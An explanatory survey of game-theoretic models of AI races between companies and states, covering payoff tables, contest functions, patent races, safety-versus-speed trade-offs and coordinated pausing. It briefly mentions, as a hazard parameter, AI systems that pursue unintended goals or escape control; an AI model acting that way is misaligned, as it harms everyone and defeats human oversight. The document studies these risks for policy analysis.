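# AI race models with several rivals and outside suppliers of capital, energy and talent

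## What a technology race is and who supplies it

A technology race is a competition in which several companies or states each try to develop the same technology first, or at least to stay ahead of the others. In artificial intelligence, the rivals are a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, and the governments that want their own country's companies to win. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most or all intellectual work as well as people do, or superintelligence, which does it far better. Each rival depends on money from investors, chips and electricity it buys, data centres it rents, and researchers it hires from a fairly small pool. Suppliers are the outsiders who provide these resources but are not trying to win the race themselves.

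American politicians and executives already talk as if the race were on. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a congressional commission that called in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the need to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had gone further in *Against racing to AGI*, which counts an actor as racing only if its AI policy is driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI before others. By that test they saw no race in 2025, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, developers were giving many models away, and talent still moved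 freely between laboratories and countries.

### Two companies, four outcomes

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe a race. Suppose the *players* are two companies, Alder and Birch. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI carefully or to race. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for one player.

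The example takes its structure from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, but the numbers are invented. The company that arrives first gets 110 and the other gets 10, so the prize for being first is 100. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 60. If only one races, it comes first three times in four and expects 85, while the careful company expects 35. If either company races, both are also exposed to a catastrophe. Suppose the expected loss from it is 10 for each company, equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. Each cell lists Alder's payoff first.

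| Expected loss of 10 each | Birch is careful | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | 60, 60 | 25, 75 |
| **Alder races** | 75, 25 | 50, 50 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If Birch is careful, Alder gets 60 by being careful and 75 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets 25 by being careful and 50 by racing. Racing is therefore Alder's best response either way, and the same is true for Birch. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both companies to race and get 50 each, although both would have got 60 if both had been careful.

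This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at RAND in 1950 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects questioned separately, each of whom does better by betraying the other.

Now raise the expected loss from 10 to 40 and leave everything else alone.

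| Expected loss of 40 each | Birch is careful | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | 60, 60 | −5, 45 |
| **Alder races** | 45, −5 | 20, 20 |

Alder now prefers to be careful if Birch is careful (60 against 45), but still prefers to race if Birch races (20 against −5). There are two equilibria, one careful and one reckless, and both companies prefer the careful one. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a trust dilemma, because each side lacks assurance about the other.

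The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the expected loss exceeds what a company gains by racing alone. Racing alone raises Alder's chance of the prize from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 25. In the notation of Abraham and colleagues, A is the payoff for arriving first, B the payoff for arriving second, x the careful side's chance of being first against a racer, and c the loss each side suffers. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game when it is smaller.

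Even in an assurance game, Alder will hold back only if it thinks Birch is likely enough to do the same. With these numbers, Alder gains c − 25 by holding back if Birch is careful and loses 25 if Birch races, so it should hold back when the chance that Birch is careful exceeds 25/c. That threshold is 62.5 per cent when the loss c is 40 and 10 per cent when it is 250.

### Which game is the AI race?

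People who want their country to race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the other side will press on, so their country must too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with such a dilemma, a one-shot game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

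In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race is a trust dilemma. They reason that racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a system that could overpower every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and would give a rival the strongest reason to attack before it was finished. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which is why they think a treaty could work even if verification were far from perfect. This conclusion depends on the gap between 10 and 2, which they argue for but do not measure.

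Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' own payoff table, which gives 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They first cut mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers of haste. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone still beats mutual restraint. So they also cut racing alone from 4 to 3, arguing that a winner may not get lasting dominance because rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone now ties with mutual restraint, but this is not quite an assurance game, since racing still never does worse than holding back. To reach an assurance game, they argue that cooperation has benefits of its own and that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race.

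The two sides may both prefer a race. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player receives a payoff of 2 per round when both are unsafe and only 1 when both are safe. Game theorists call this a Deadlock, and it poses no dilemma because fast, unsafe development produces more. Accumulated risk can turn this into a dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety is better only if the risk, which falls on each player separately, exceeds about 13 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 therefore disagree about which game is being played, rather than about strategy.

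### The shared hazard

The loss in the two tables is a shared hazard, a risk of catastrophe that harms every rival, whoever causes it. The standard example in AI is loss of control. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system need not be hostile to do such harm. It could pursue a goal its makers never intended and use up resources that people need, and the country that built it would be no safer than the one that came second. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls such a risk "non-excludable," an economists' term, because no actor can opt out of it.

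Each rival counts only part of this hazard. In the table with an expected loss of 10, when Alder alone switches from careful to racing, Alder gains 15 and Birch loses 35. Any increase in Alder's expected prize comes from Birch, so their combined loss of 20 is the hazard, 10 for each company. Alder takes account of only its own 10, and neither payoff includes harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make this explicit in a model of two firms. A disaster matters to these firms only because it ends their profits, and if they also counted losses to society, slowing down together would be easier to sustain.

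Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes much more pessimistically that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect once a race is under way. Suppose deploying AGI costs 10, the system stays under control with probability 0.8, and failure causes each of two states a loss of 100. The winner takes the whole value of the technology. A planner acting for both states would deploy only if that value exceeded 62.5. A lone state, counting only its own loss, would deploy above 37.5. In Tan's race, each state deploys once the value reaches 12.5. If the loss to each state rises to 1,000, the planner's threshold rises to 512.5 and the lone state's to 262.5, but the racers' threshold stays at 12.5. Each state suffers the same loss whether it leads or follows, so the loss does not affect its choice between the two.

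The algebra is right, but the comparison is narrow. Tan's states choose between going first and letting the other go first, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. They don't have the option that nobody goes. This is like looking only at the right-hand column of the two tables, where Birch is already racing and Alder gains 25 by racing whether the expected loss is 10 or 40. The size of the hazard matters in the left-hand column, before either side has committed, which is the situation Abraham and colleagues describe.

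Even against a rival who is sure to race, the hazard drops out only if a second racer adds no danger of its own. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that it does add some. In their model the danger depends on who wins: a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, and a winner that put safety first never does. A cautious state therefore protects everyone in the cases where it happens to win. Take two equally strong states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology. Their formulas then give three ranges:

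- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe victory is worth, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9 times, caution is best even against a rival who races.

When one state is ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader holds back while the laggard races. Much of the disagreement over whether fear of catastrophe can restrain a race therefore depends on how much risk a second racer adds to the risk created by the first, a factual question that cannot be answered from these models.

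### Effort and its price

Real companies do not pick between two speeds. They decide how much to spend, and for that economists use a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning. In the simplest version, which carries the name of the economist Gordon Tullock and comes from general contest theory, not from work on AI, a rival's chance of winning is its share of total effort. If Alder spends a and Birch spends b on a prize of 100, Alder's expected profit is

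100 × a / (a + b) − a.

Alder should keep spending until one more unit of money adds exactly one unit of expected prize. Each extra unit adds about 100 × b / (a + b)², so Alder should stop when this equals 1. Birch's condition is the same with a and b swapped, so in equilibrium the two spend the same amount. Setting a = b gives 100 / (4a) = 1, so a = 25. Each rival spends a quarter of the prize, wins half the time and expects a profit of 50 − 25 = 25.

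Between them they have spent 50 to settle who gets 100. Had each spent 5, the odds would have been the same and each would have expected 45. But that restraint would not last, because Alder's best response to a rival spending 5 is to spend about 17, for an expected profit of about 60. The contest has the logic of a prisoner's dilemma even with no catastrophe in it. (Contests with three or more rivals spend a larger part of the prize in total.)

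Roussel and colleagues instead let the chance of winning depend on the difference between the rivals' capabilities, relative to how uncertain the technology is. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73 per cent chance when uncertainty is 0.1 and 62 per cent when it is 0.2. A rival with no capability can still win under this rule, but not under the share formula.

### Suppliers

The 50 that Alder and Birch spend is income for their suppliers. Investors put up the money, chip makers sell processors, and cloud companies rent out data centres full of them. Energy-rich states offer electricity and sites, and skilled people sell their labour. A company that rents out computing power while training its own leading models is both a supplier and a rival.

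The simplest models represent a supplier only by the price it charges. Suppose effort costs 1 per unit and the price then halves for everyone. In the share contest, each rival now buys 50 units of effort instead of 25. Each still spends 25 and still has a one-half chance of winning, but the race is faster. If speed adds to the shared hazard, the lower price makes both rivals worse off.

A supplier becomes a strategic player when its decisions about price, quantity or customers change what the rivals do, and it takes that into account when deciding. If a sole chip maker charges Alder 1 per unit and Birch 2, the same calculation gives Alder a two-in-three chance of winning. Alder's expected profit rises from 25 to about 44, and Birch's falls to about 11. Alder would pay up to 19 for that arrangement and Birch would pay to prevent it, so the chip maker can sell favorable treatment as well as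 chips. A supplier has this power when rivals cannot easily go elsewhere and it is free to treat them differently. One engineer among thousands does not have it. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so the supply is far from an anonymous market. Governments can also create this power by decree. Abraham and colleagues recall that successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to keep critical inputs from competitors.

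The two-player models above include none of this. Abraham and colleagues let a country speed up by moving resources away from safety, and Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and national income into a single number for how far one state leads the other. Yet they defend having only two players on the grounds that few places have the computing infrastructure and talent that superintelligence would need, which means that supply partly determines the number of racers.

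## How the number of rivals changes speed and safety

Suppose a third company, Cedar, joins Alder and Birch. Some models predict that everyone will speed up and the danger will grow. Others predict that each company will ease off, and in one model the danger is greatest with two rivals. The models disagree mostly because they differ in what they hold fixed when a rival is added and in whose actions they treat as dangerous.

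The share contest already shows the problem. With n equal rivals and effort that costs 1 per unit, each rival spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize, and together they spend (n − 1)/n of it. For a prize of 100:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 4 | 19 | 75 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When Cedar enters, Alder slows down, but the industry's total effort rises. Three rivals are more dangerous than two if every unit of effort adds some risk, but slightly safer if only the fastest company can cause a catastrophe, because that company's effort falls from 25 units to 22.

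These figures assume that rivals judge their own chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2024) finds that with two rivals, overconfidence in either one lowers the effort of both. With more than two, overconfidence can raise effort above the level in the table, and even push total spending above the value of the prize.

### Patent races and dropouts

Economists studied the same question in the 1970s with models of patent races. In these models, the first firm to make an invention takes the whole prize, and spending more raises a firm's chance of making it in any given month. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays its whole research cost at the start. An extra rival makes each firm more likely to lose the race and waste that money, so each firm invests less. The first discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking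 for it.

*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption by having firms spend continuously until one of them wins. With this change, each firm's effort rises with the number of rivals. A firm that wins gains the prize V but gives up its place in the race, which is worth W. It therefore raises its spending x until h′(x) × (V − W) = 1, where h′(x) is the extra chance of discovery from one more unit of spending. More rivals reduce W, which increases V − W, so each firm spends more.

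Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's can give very different results. Suppose a firm must quadruple its spending to double its discovery rate, with no discounting or fixed costs. When a third firm joins two others, Loury's formulas imply that each firm invests 11 per cent less and the industry's discovery rate rises by 41 per cent. Lee and Wilde's imply that each firm spends 44 per cent more per month and the industry's rate rises by 80 per cent. An AI company has both upfront and ongoing costs. A data centre built before training starts is closer to Loury's assumption, while salaries and rented chips are closer to Lee and Wilde's.

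In both models, a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of a discovery today. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that this is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead. They contrasted these models with ones that leave out luck, where even the smallest lead lets one firm keep all the others out. If AI were like that, adding a third company that started well behind would have no effect.

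Weak rivals can also drop out because they cannot cover their costs. Suppose each company wants the best possible chance of being first and will spend as long as it expects to break even. The prize is again 100. A company's chance of winning is its own effort divided by everyone's total effort plus 10. The 10 allows for the chance that none of them succeeds. Alder pays 1 for a unit of effort, Birch 1.25 and Cedar 2. Alder can then break even until total effort reaches 90, Birch until it reaches 70 and Cedar until it reaches 40. So Alder supplies all 90 units, and the other two would lose money by joining in. Economists call this an all-pay contest, because losers pay as well as winners. In this example, a newcomer matters only if it can match Alder's cost per unit of effort.

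The result depends on what Alder wants. If it aimed for profit, it would exert only about 22 units of effort when alone, which is low enough for Birch to enter. Alder would then settle at 16 units and Birch at 54, and the company with the higher costs would be more likely to win. Cedar would still stay out.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the possibility of catastrophe to these contests, and much of the later work on AI races starts from its model. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

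A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in n. Balancing the gain, s × e/μ, against the cost, 1/n, gives

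s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

When there are more teams, each one loses less by cutting corners, because its safety is less likely to be what matters. When μ and e both equal 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five.

If every team knows every capability, the best team always wins, and it needs to cut safety only enough to stay ahead of the second-best. The gap between those two tends to be smaller in a larger field, so the best team has to cut more. With the same numbers, the probability of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams, 75 for three and 83 for five. Armstrong and colleagues compared the cases and concluded, surprisingly, that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities.

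More teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only teams with low capability take risks, and such a team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With a μ of 1, the same increase in teams raises the probability from 56 to 72 per cent.

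Losing teams cause no danger in this model, however careless they are. The teams also do not choose how fast to go or how much to spend.

### From two labs to four

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models frontier AI companies, or "labs", each of which can cause a catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its systems more capable, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers.

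Going slower has two effects on risk. Safety researchers have more time to learn, which makes every later step less dangerous, but the world also spends more months with dangerous systems in use. With Gan's numbers, the learning outweighs the exposure over the range that matters. *V* is the value of a month, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. (Cumulative hazard adds up the monthly risks. A total of 0.12 means about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe.)

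Now suppose that one of N equal labs considers arriving a month sooner.

1. **The danger.** If all the labs sped up by a month, the hazard would rise by V. One lab carries one Nth of the industry's hazard, so by speeding up alone it adds V/N.
2. **The gain.** The lab gets its money a month earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate r. It is also more likely to win the prize, which is commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against any rival by e^κ, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and κ measures how much arriving early matters. If π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, the better odds are worth κ(N − 1)π/N of what the lab expects to receive.
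3. **The balance.** The lab stops speeding up when V/N equals r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. A lab delays another month only if doing so lowers the hazard by at least the hurdle.

With three labs, the discount rate r is 0.25 per cent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. A one-month head start then raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to 35 per cent, and the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points are ordinary discounting, 0.5 arise because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the other two, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. A common rule that set the same research share for every lab would leave only the 0.25, because no lab could gain on another and each would take account of the danger to all three.

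Adding another lab raises the hurdle because it gives each lab one more rival to take the prize from and leaves each responsible for a smaller part of the hazard.

| | Hurdle, per cent a month | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
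| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a fifth lab makes no difference once the labs put 95 per cent of their resources into research, because the other 5 per cent goes to safety and they have no more to move.

The figures in the row for three labs are largely inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed the 50 per cent research share and the size of the prize, then chose κ so that three labs would settle on that share. The model itself produces the change when the number of labs moves away from three, and that change is sensitive to κ. If κ were half as large, even three labs would use only 8 per cent of their computing power for research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 per cent.

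The hurdle also depends on how dangerous the race is. With three labs, it is 1.7 per cent a month if racing at full speed carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because the labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize to compete for. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months.

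Counting only a third of the danger makes every reason for speed weigh three times as much, so the hurdle's three parts should not be read as shares of the blame. Without the contest, three labs would put 0.33 per cent of their computing power into research and face a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they kept the contest but each counted all of the danger from its own research, the figures would be 3.1 and 33 per cent. Neither force alone produces anything like the race at 50 per cent.

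An extra lab does not directly add danger in these calculations, because Gan divides a fixed industry hazard among the labs. Four labs are together exactly as dangerous as two moving at the same speed. Each lab also brings its own computing power, so the calculations do not show what happens when more firms share a fixed pool.

Gan also tries the alternative, in which each lab carries a fixed hazard equal to one third of the original total. The hurdle is then 7.5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, the prize becomes a smaller part of what each lab expects to receive, and research may slow down. Total danger still rises with each added lab, up to five, because something can go wrong in more places.

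### Publishing everything at once

Gan finds that the race would end, without limits on anyone's research, if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All labs would then work from the same frontier, and none could get ahead. A lab that did more research would move every lab closer to both the danger and the reward. It would weigh the full hazard created by its own contribution against the benefit of arriving sooner, and stop where V = r, the same condition as under the common rule.

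Real publication would be delayed and incomplete. A delay of a few months gives the publishing lab a head start, and research that a lab keeps secret brings back the reason to race. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the findings too. It also counts only the danger from AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, not the harm that people might do with published systems.

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) analyses a race in which companies choose whether to publish their AI models. Each company wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest gap behind it. A company that opens its model gains from outsiders' improvements and recruits more easily, but its rivals learn from the model. It should publish if its own gain exceeds the improvement in its best rival's position, bearing in mind that the best rival may be a different company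 after publication.

Companies that are behind have more reason to publish their findings. Suppose Alder is at 10 and Birch at 6. If Birch publishes, it might gain 2 and give Alder only 0.5, because Alder already knows most of what Birch knows. Birch's gap shrinks from 4 to 2.5. If Alder publishes, it might gain 1 and give Birch 3, which cuts Alder's lead from 4 to 2. A third company affects Alder's decision only if it is Alder's closest rival or would become so by using Alder's findings. The model of Mladenovic and colleagues doesn't include a catastrophe, so companies in it don't consider that risk when deciding whether to publish. Still, the model suggests a difficulty for Gan's proposal, which requires every company to publish, including the leader.

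### Why two rivals might be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about extra rivals. In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the player's chance of winning, but if any player goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

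Only the loosest player affects the risk. Any player with tighter restrictions can therefore relax them up to that level and improve its odds without adding any danger. So in equilibrium all players choose the same level, even if some care much less about winning than others. The player who values winning most decides what that level is, because it is the first to be tempted to go further. (If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, there is no point in keeping one's own, so complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too. Polborn compares the safest equilibrium in each case.)

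With more players, a small advance is less likely to put one player ahead of all the others. The harm from a catastrophe hardly changes, since, in Polborn's words, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". The incentive to loosen restrictions therefore falls faster than the incentive to keep them.

For a risk that grows in proportion to looseness, Polborn derives the probability of catastrophe as

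1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)].

Here π is the value of winning to the most eager player, on a scale where catastrophe is a loss of 1, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the player with the stronger technology. If π is 0.1 and α is 3, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7 per cent with two players, 6.1 per cent with three and 4.5 per cent with five. If α is 30, so that even a small advantage is nearly decisive, the probabilities are 42, 39 and 32 per cent. Adding players reduces the risk, but by much less than making the contest less decisive would.

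Adding a rival makes the race safer only if the newcomer is no more reckless than the existing players. The result applies only when the highest value any player places on winning stays fixed. If the third player values winning twice as much as the first two, with π at 0.2 and α at 3, the probability rises from 6.7 to 11 per cent.

It also requires that the gain from winning be no larger than the loss from a catastrophe, so that π is at most 1. Polborn thinks this is a mild assumption, because a player with a π of exactly 1 would accept a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. The assumption is plausible if catastrophe means death. But a company that counts only its own profits may gain more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe, and in Gan's model the prize is worth three times what a lab keeps if it survives but loses.

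This difference explains much of the disagreement between the two. Write P for the prize and B for what a player keeps by surviving, whether or not it wins. Apart from κ and α, the temptation to get ahead is the same expression in both models:

((N − 1)/N) × P/(P + NB).

When the prize, P, is smaller than B, as Polborn assumes, this is largest with two rivals. When P is three times B, as Gan assumes, it is largest with three, which is why the hurdle peaks at three once each lab has its own fixed hazard. If P were ten times B, it would peak at four.

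The two models also differ on how dangers add up. Polborn's model has a single danger threshold for the technology, so a third company working at the same level adds no risk. This fits a danger that lies in the technology, for instance if any system above a certain capability would escape control. In Gan's model, each lab can have its own accident. If one training run can go wrong while another goes well, every additional company adds another chance of disaster, as in Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab.

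| Model | Held fixed as rivals join | Effect of one more rival |
|---|---|---|
| Share contest | Prize and price of effort | Each does less, the total rises |
| Loury | Prize; firms pay at the start | Each invests less, discovery comes sooner |
| Lee and Wilde | Prize; firms pay until someone wins | Each invests more, discovery comes sooner |
| All-pay contest with break-even spending | Prize and each company's costs | None, unless the newcomer can match the strongest |
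| Armstrong and colleagues | Range of capability, enmity; only the winner can cause a disaster | More danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal |
| Gan, fixed industry hazard | Each lab's computing power; total hazard at a given speed | Faster and more dangerous, until research reaches its ceiling |
| Gan, fixed hazard per lab | Each lab's computing power and hazard | Research may slow after the third lab, but total danger rises up to five |
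| Mladenovic and colleagues | What each company gains or gives away by publishing | Changes a company's decision to publish only if the newcomer is, or would become, its best rival |
| Polborn | The most eager player's valuation; one threshold for all | Less danger, if the prize is worth no more than the loss from catastrophe |

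## When rival developers slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would call for a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men were describing an assurance game. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask how far rivals can cooperate without an enforcer, just by watching each other.

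### Stopping in full view

In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed. Each can stop at any time but cannot start again. The danger comes from pushing the technology forward and ends once both firms have stopped. As in Polborn's model, it depends only on the firm that has gone furthest. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built.

Suppose Alder and Birch are level and Alder believes that Birch is about to stop. If Alder goes on a little longer, its future profits rise by some percentage, but it risks losing all of them. It should continue while the percentage gain exceeds the hazard. The level at which the two become equal is a ceiling, and no equilibrium takes the technology past it, for the following reasons:

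1. If Alder stops at the ceiling, Birch sees this. Birch now has a rival that will never advance again, and another step is not worth the risk, so Birch stops too.
2. Alder can therefore end the race by stopping.
3. If Alder goes on instead, the best it can hope for is that Birch stays put, and even then the risk outweighs the gain.

No firm has to punish another, because once Alder stops, Birch wants to stop too. The argument also works for more than two firms. If Cedar is the last one still running, it prefers to stop. Birch knows this, so it can stop and expect Cedar to follow. Alder can therefore stop first and expect both to follow.

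However, more firms raise the ceiling. In one of the paper's examples, firms share a market, and the percentage gain from advancing is β + γ/2 for two level firms, where β is the profit from better technology itself and γ measures how strongly the market favours the leader. For n firms, the same algebra gives β + γ(1 − 1/n). The table uses values from the paper's graphs, with β at 0.3, γ at 1, and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4.

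| Firms | Technology level at the ceiling | Chance of disaster on the way there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 92% |

These values are illustrative, but they show that rivals can stop without an enforcer and still stop far too late. There is also a lower bound, the level at which a firm would stop if its only rival had made no progress. With the same values, this level is 1.9, where the chance of disaster is already 44 per cent, so even a firm with no serious competitor would accept that much risk for profit.

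Two firms cannot simply agree to stop together before the ceiling. If both planned to, Alder would gain by continuing after Birch had stopped for good. So they either stop at different times below the ceiling or both continue until they reach it. If firms could resume, the threat of resuming might support an earlier halt, although Fudenberg and Koh point out that such threats could also keep a race going past the ceiling.

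The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If existing systems stay dangerous, stopping avoids only the further increase in risk, so a severe but constant risk would not make any firm stop. A higher background risk would prolong the race, because the firms would have less of a future to protect. If firms just behind the leader also add to the danger, one firm's exit makes the race safer for those still in it. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could embolden them to race for longer.

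### Late news and rivals who may never stop

If Birch learns of Alder's stop only after a delay, Alder falls behind in the meantime, and the danger continues because Birch is still advancing. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium.

In the paper's worked example, with time measured in years, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers it at 25 per cent. The discount rate is 10 per cent, and disasters arrive at a rate of one a year. Racing forever is then worth 1.2 years of current profit, while stopping together is worth ten. Stopping first is worthwhile unless the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. If the disaster rate were only just above the 50 per cent gain from a firm's own progress, the limit would still be five years.

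Shorter delays cause a milder problem. Each firm would rather stop second, so both keep racing past the ceiling. But the advantage of stopping second lasts only until the news arrives, and both firms lose from every extra day of racing. If the delay is short enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to it.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years:

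- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 per cent, both race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once is an equilibrium, and so is racing forever.
- Above 17 per cent, endless racing between two willing firms becomes unlikely. At 50 per cent, its probability is at most 4 per cent.

These thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous that almost any chance of a joint stop is worth taking.

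Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make things worse when trust is low. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at 8 per cent. If the news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive, the two can still stop together on a known date, because each would lose too much by waiting for proof. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait until it sees the other stop, so neither does. If it takes less than 7 months, the rival can respond soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

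The analysis of trust covers only two firms. When there are more, a firm that stops needs all of its rivals to stop too, since any one of them can keep advancing the frontier. If a firm is 90 per cent sure that each of four rivals will stop, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 66 per cent sure that all four will.

### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down, pause and resume. It adds a safety threshold that represents the state of alignment research or institutions. The threshold rises at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, the hazard grows with the distance between them and continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

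Firms can race at top speed, or they can pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader waits, unless it prefers to extend its lead first, and the firms advance together once they are level.

Suppose that at top speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20 per cent a year and its rival's lowers it by 10. Safety advances at half of top speed, and the discount rate is 30 per cent a year. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains half of the difference between 20 and 10, which is 5 per cent a year. A firm that slows down while its rival races regardless gives up half of 20, or 10 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two figures with the hazard that racing brings:

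| Hazard of racing, per year | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

At a hazard of 9 per cent, pacing is worth 4 years of current profit to each firm, and racing is worth about 3.4. Both would rather pace, but they race if each expects the other to. Slowing down alone doesn't help a firm that is level with its rival, because the rival pushes the frontier past the threshold anyway. If the hazard is above 10 per cent, a leader gains by waiting at the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows down.

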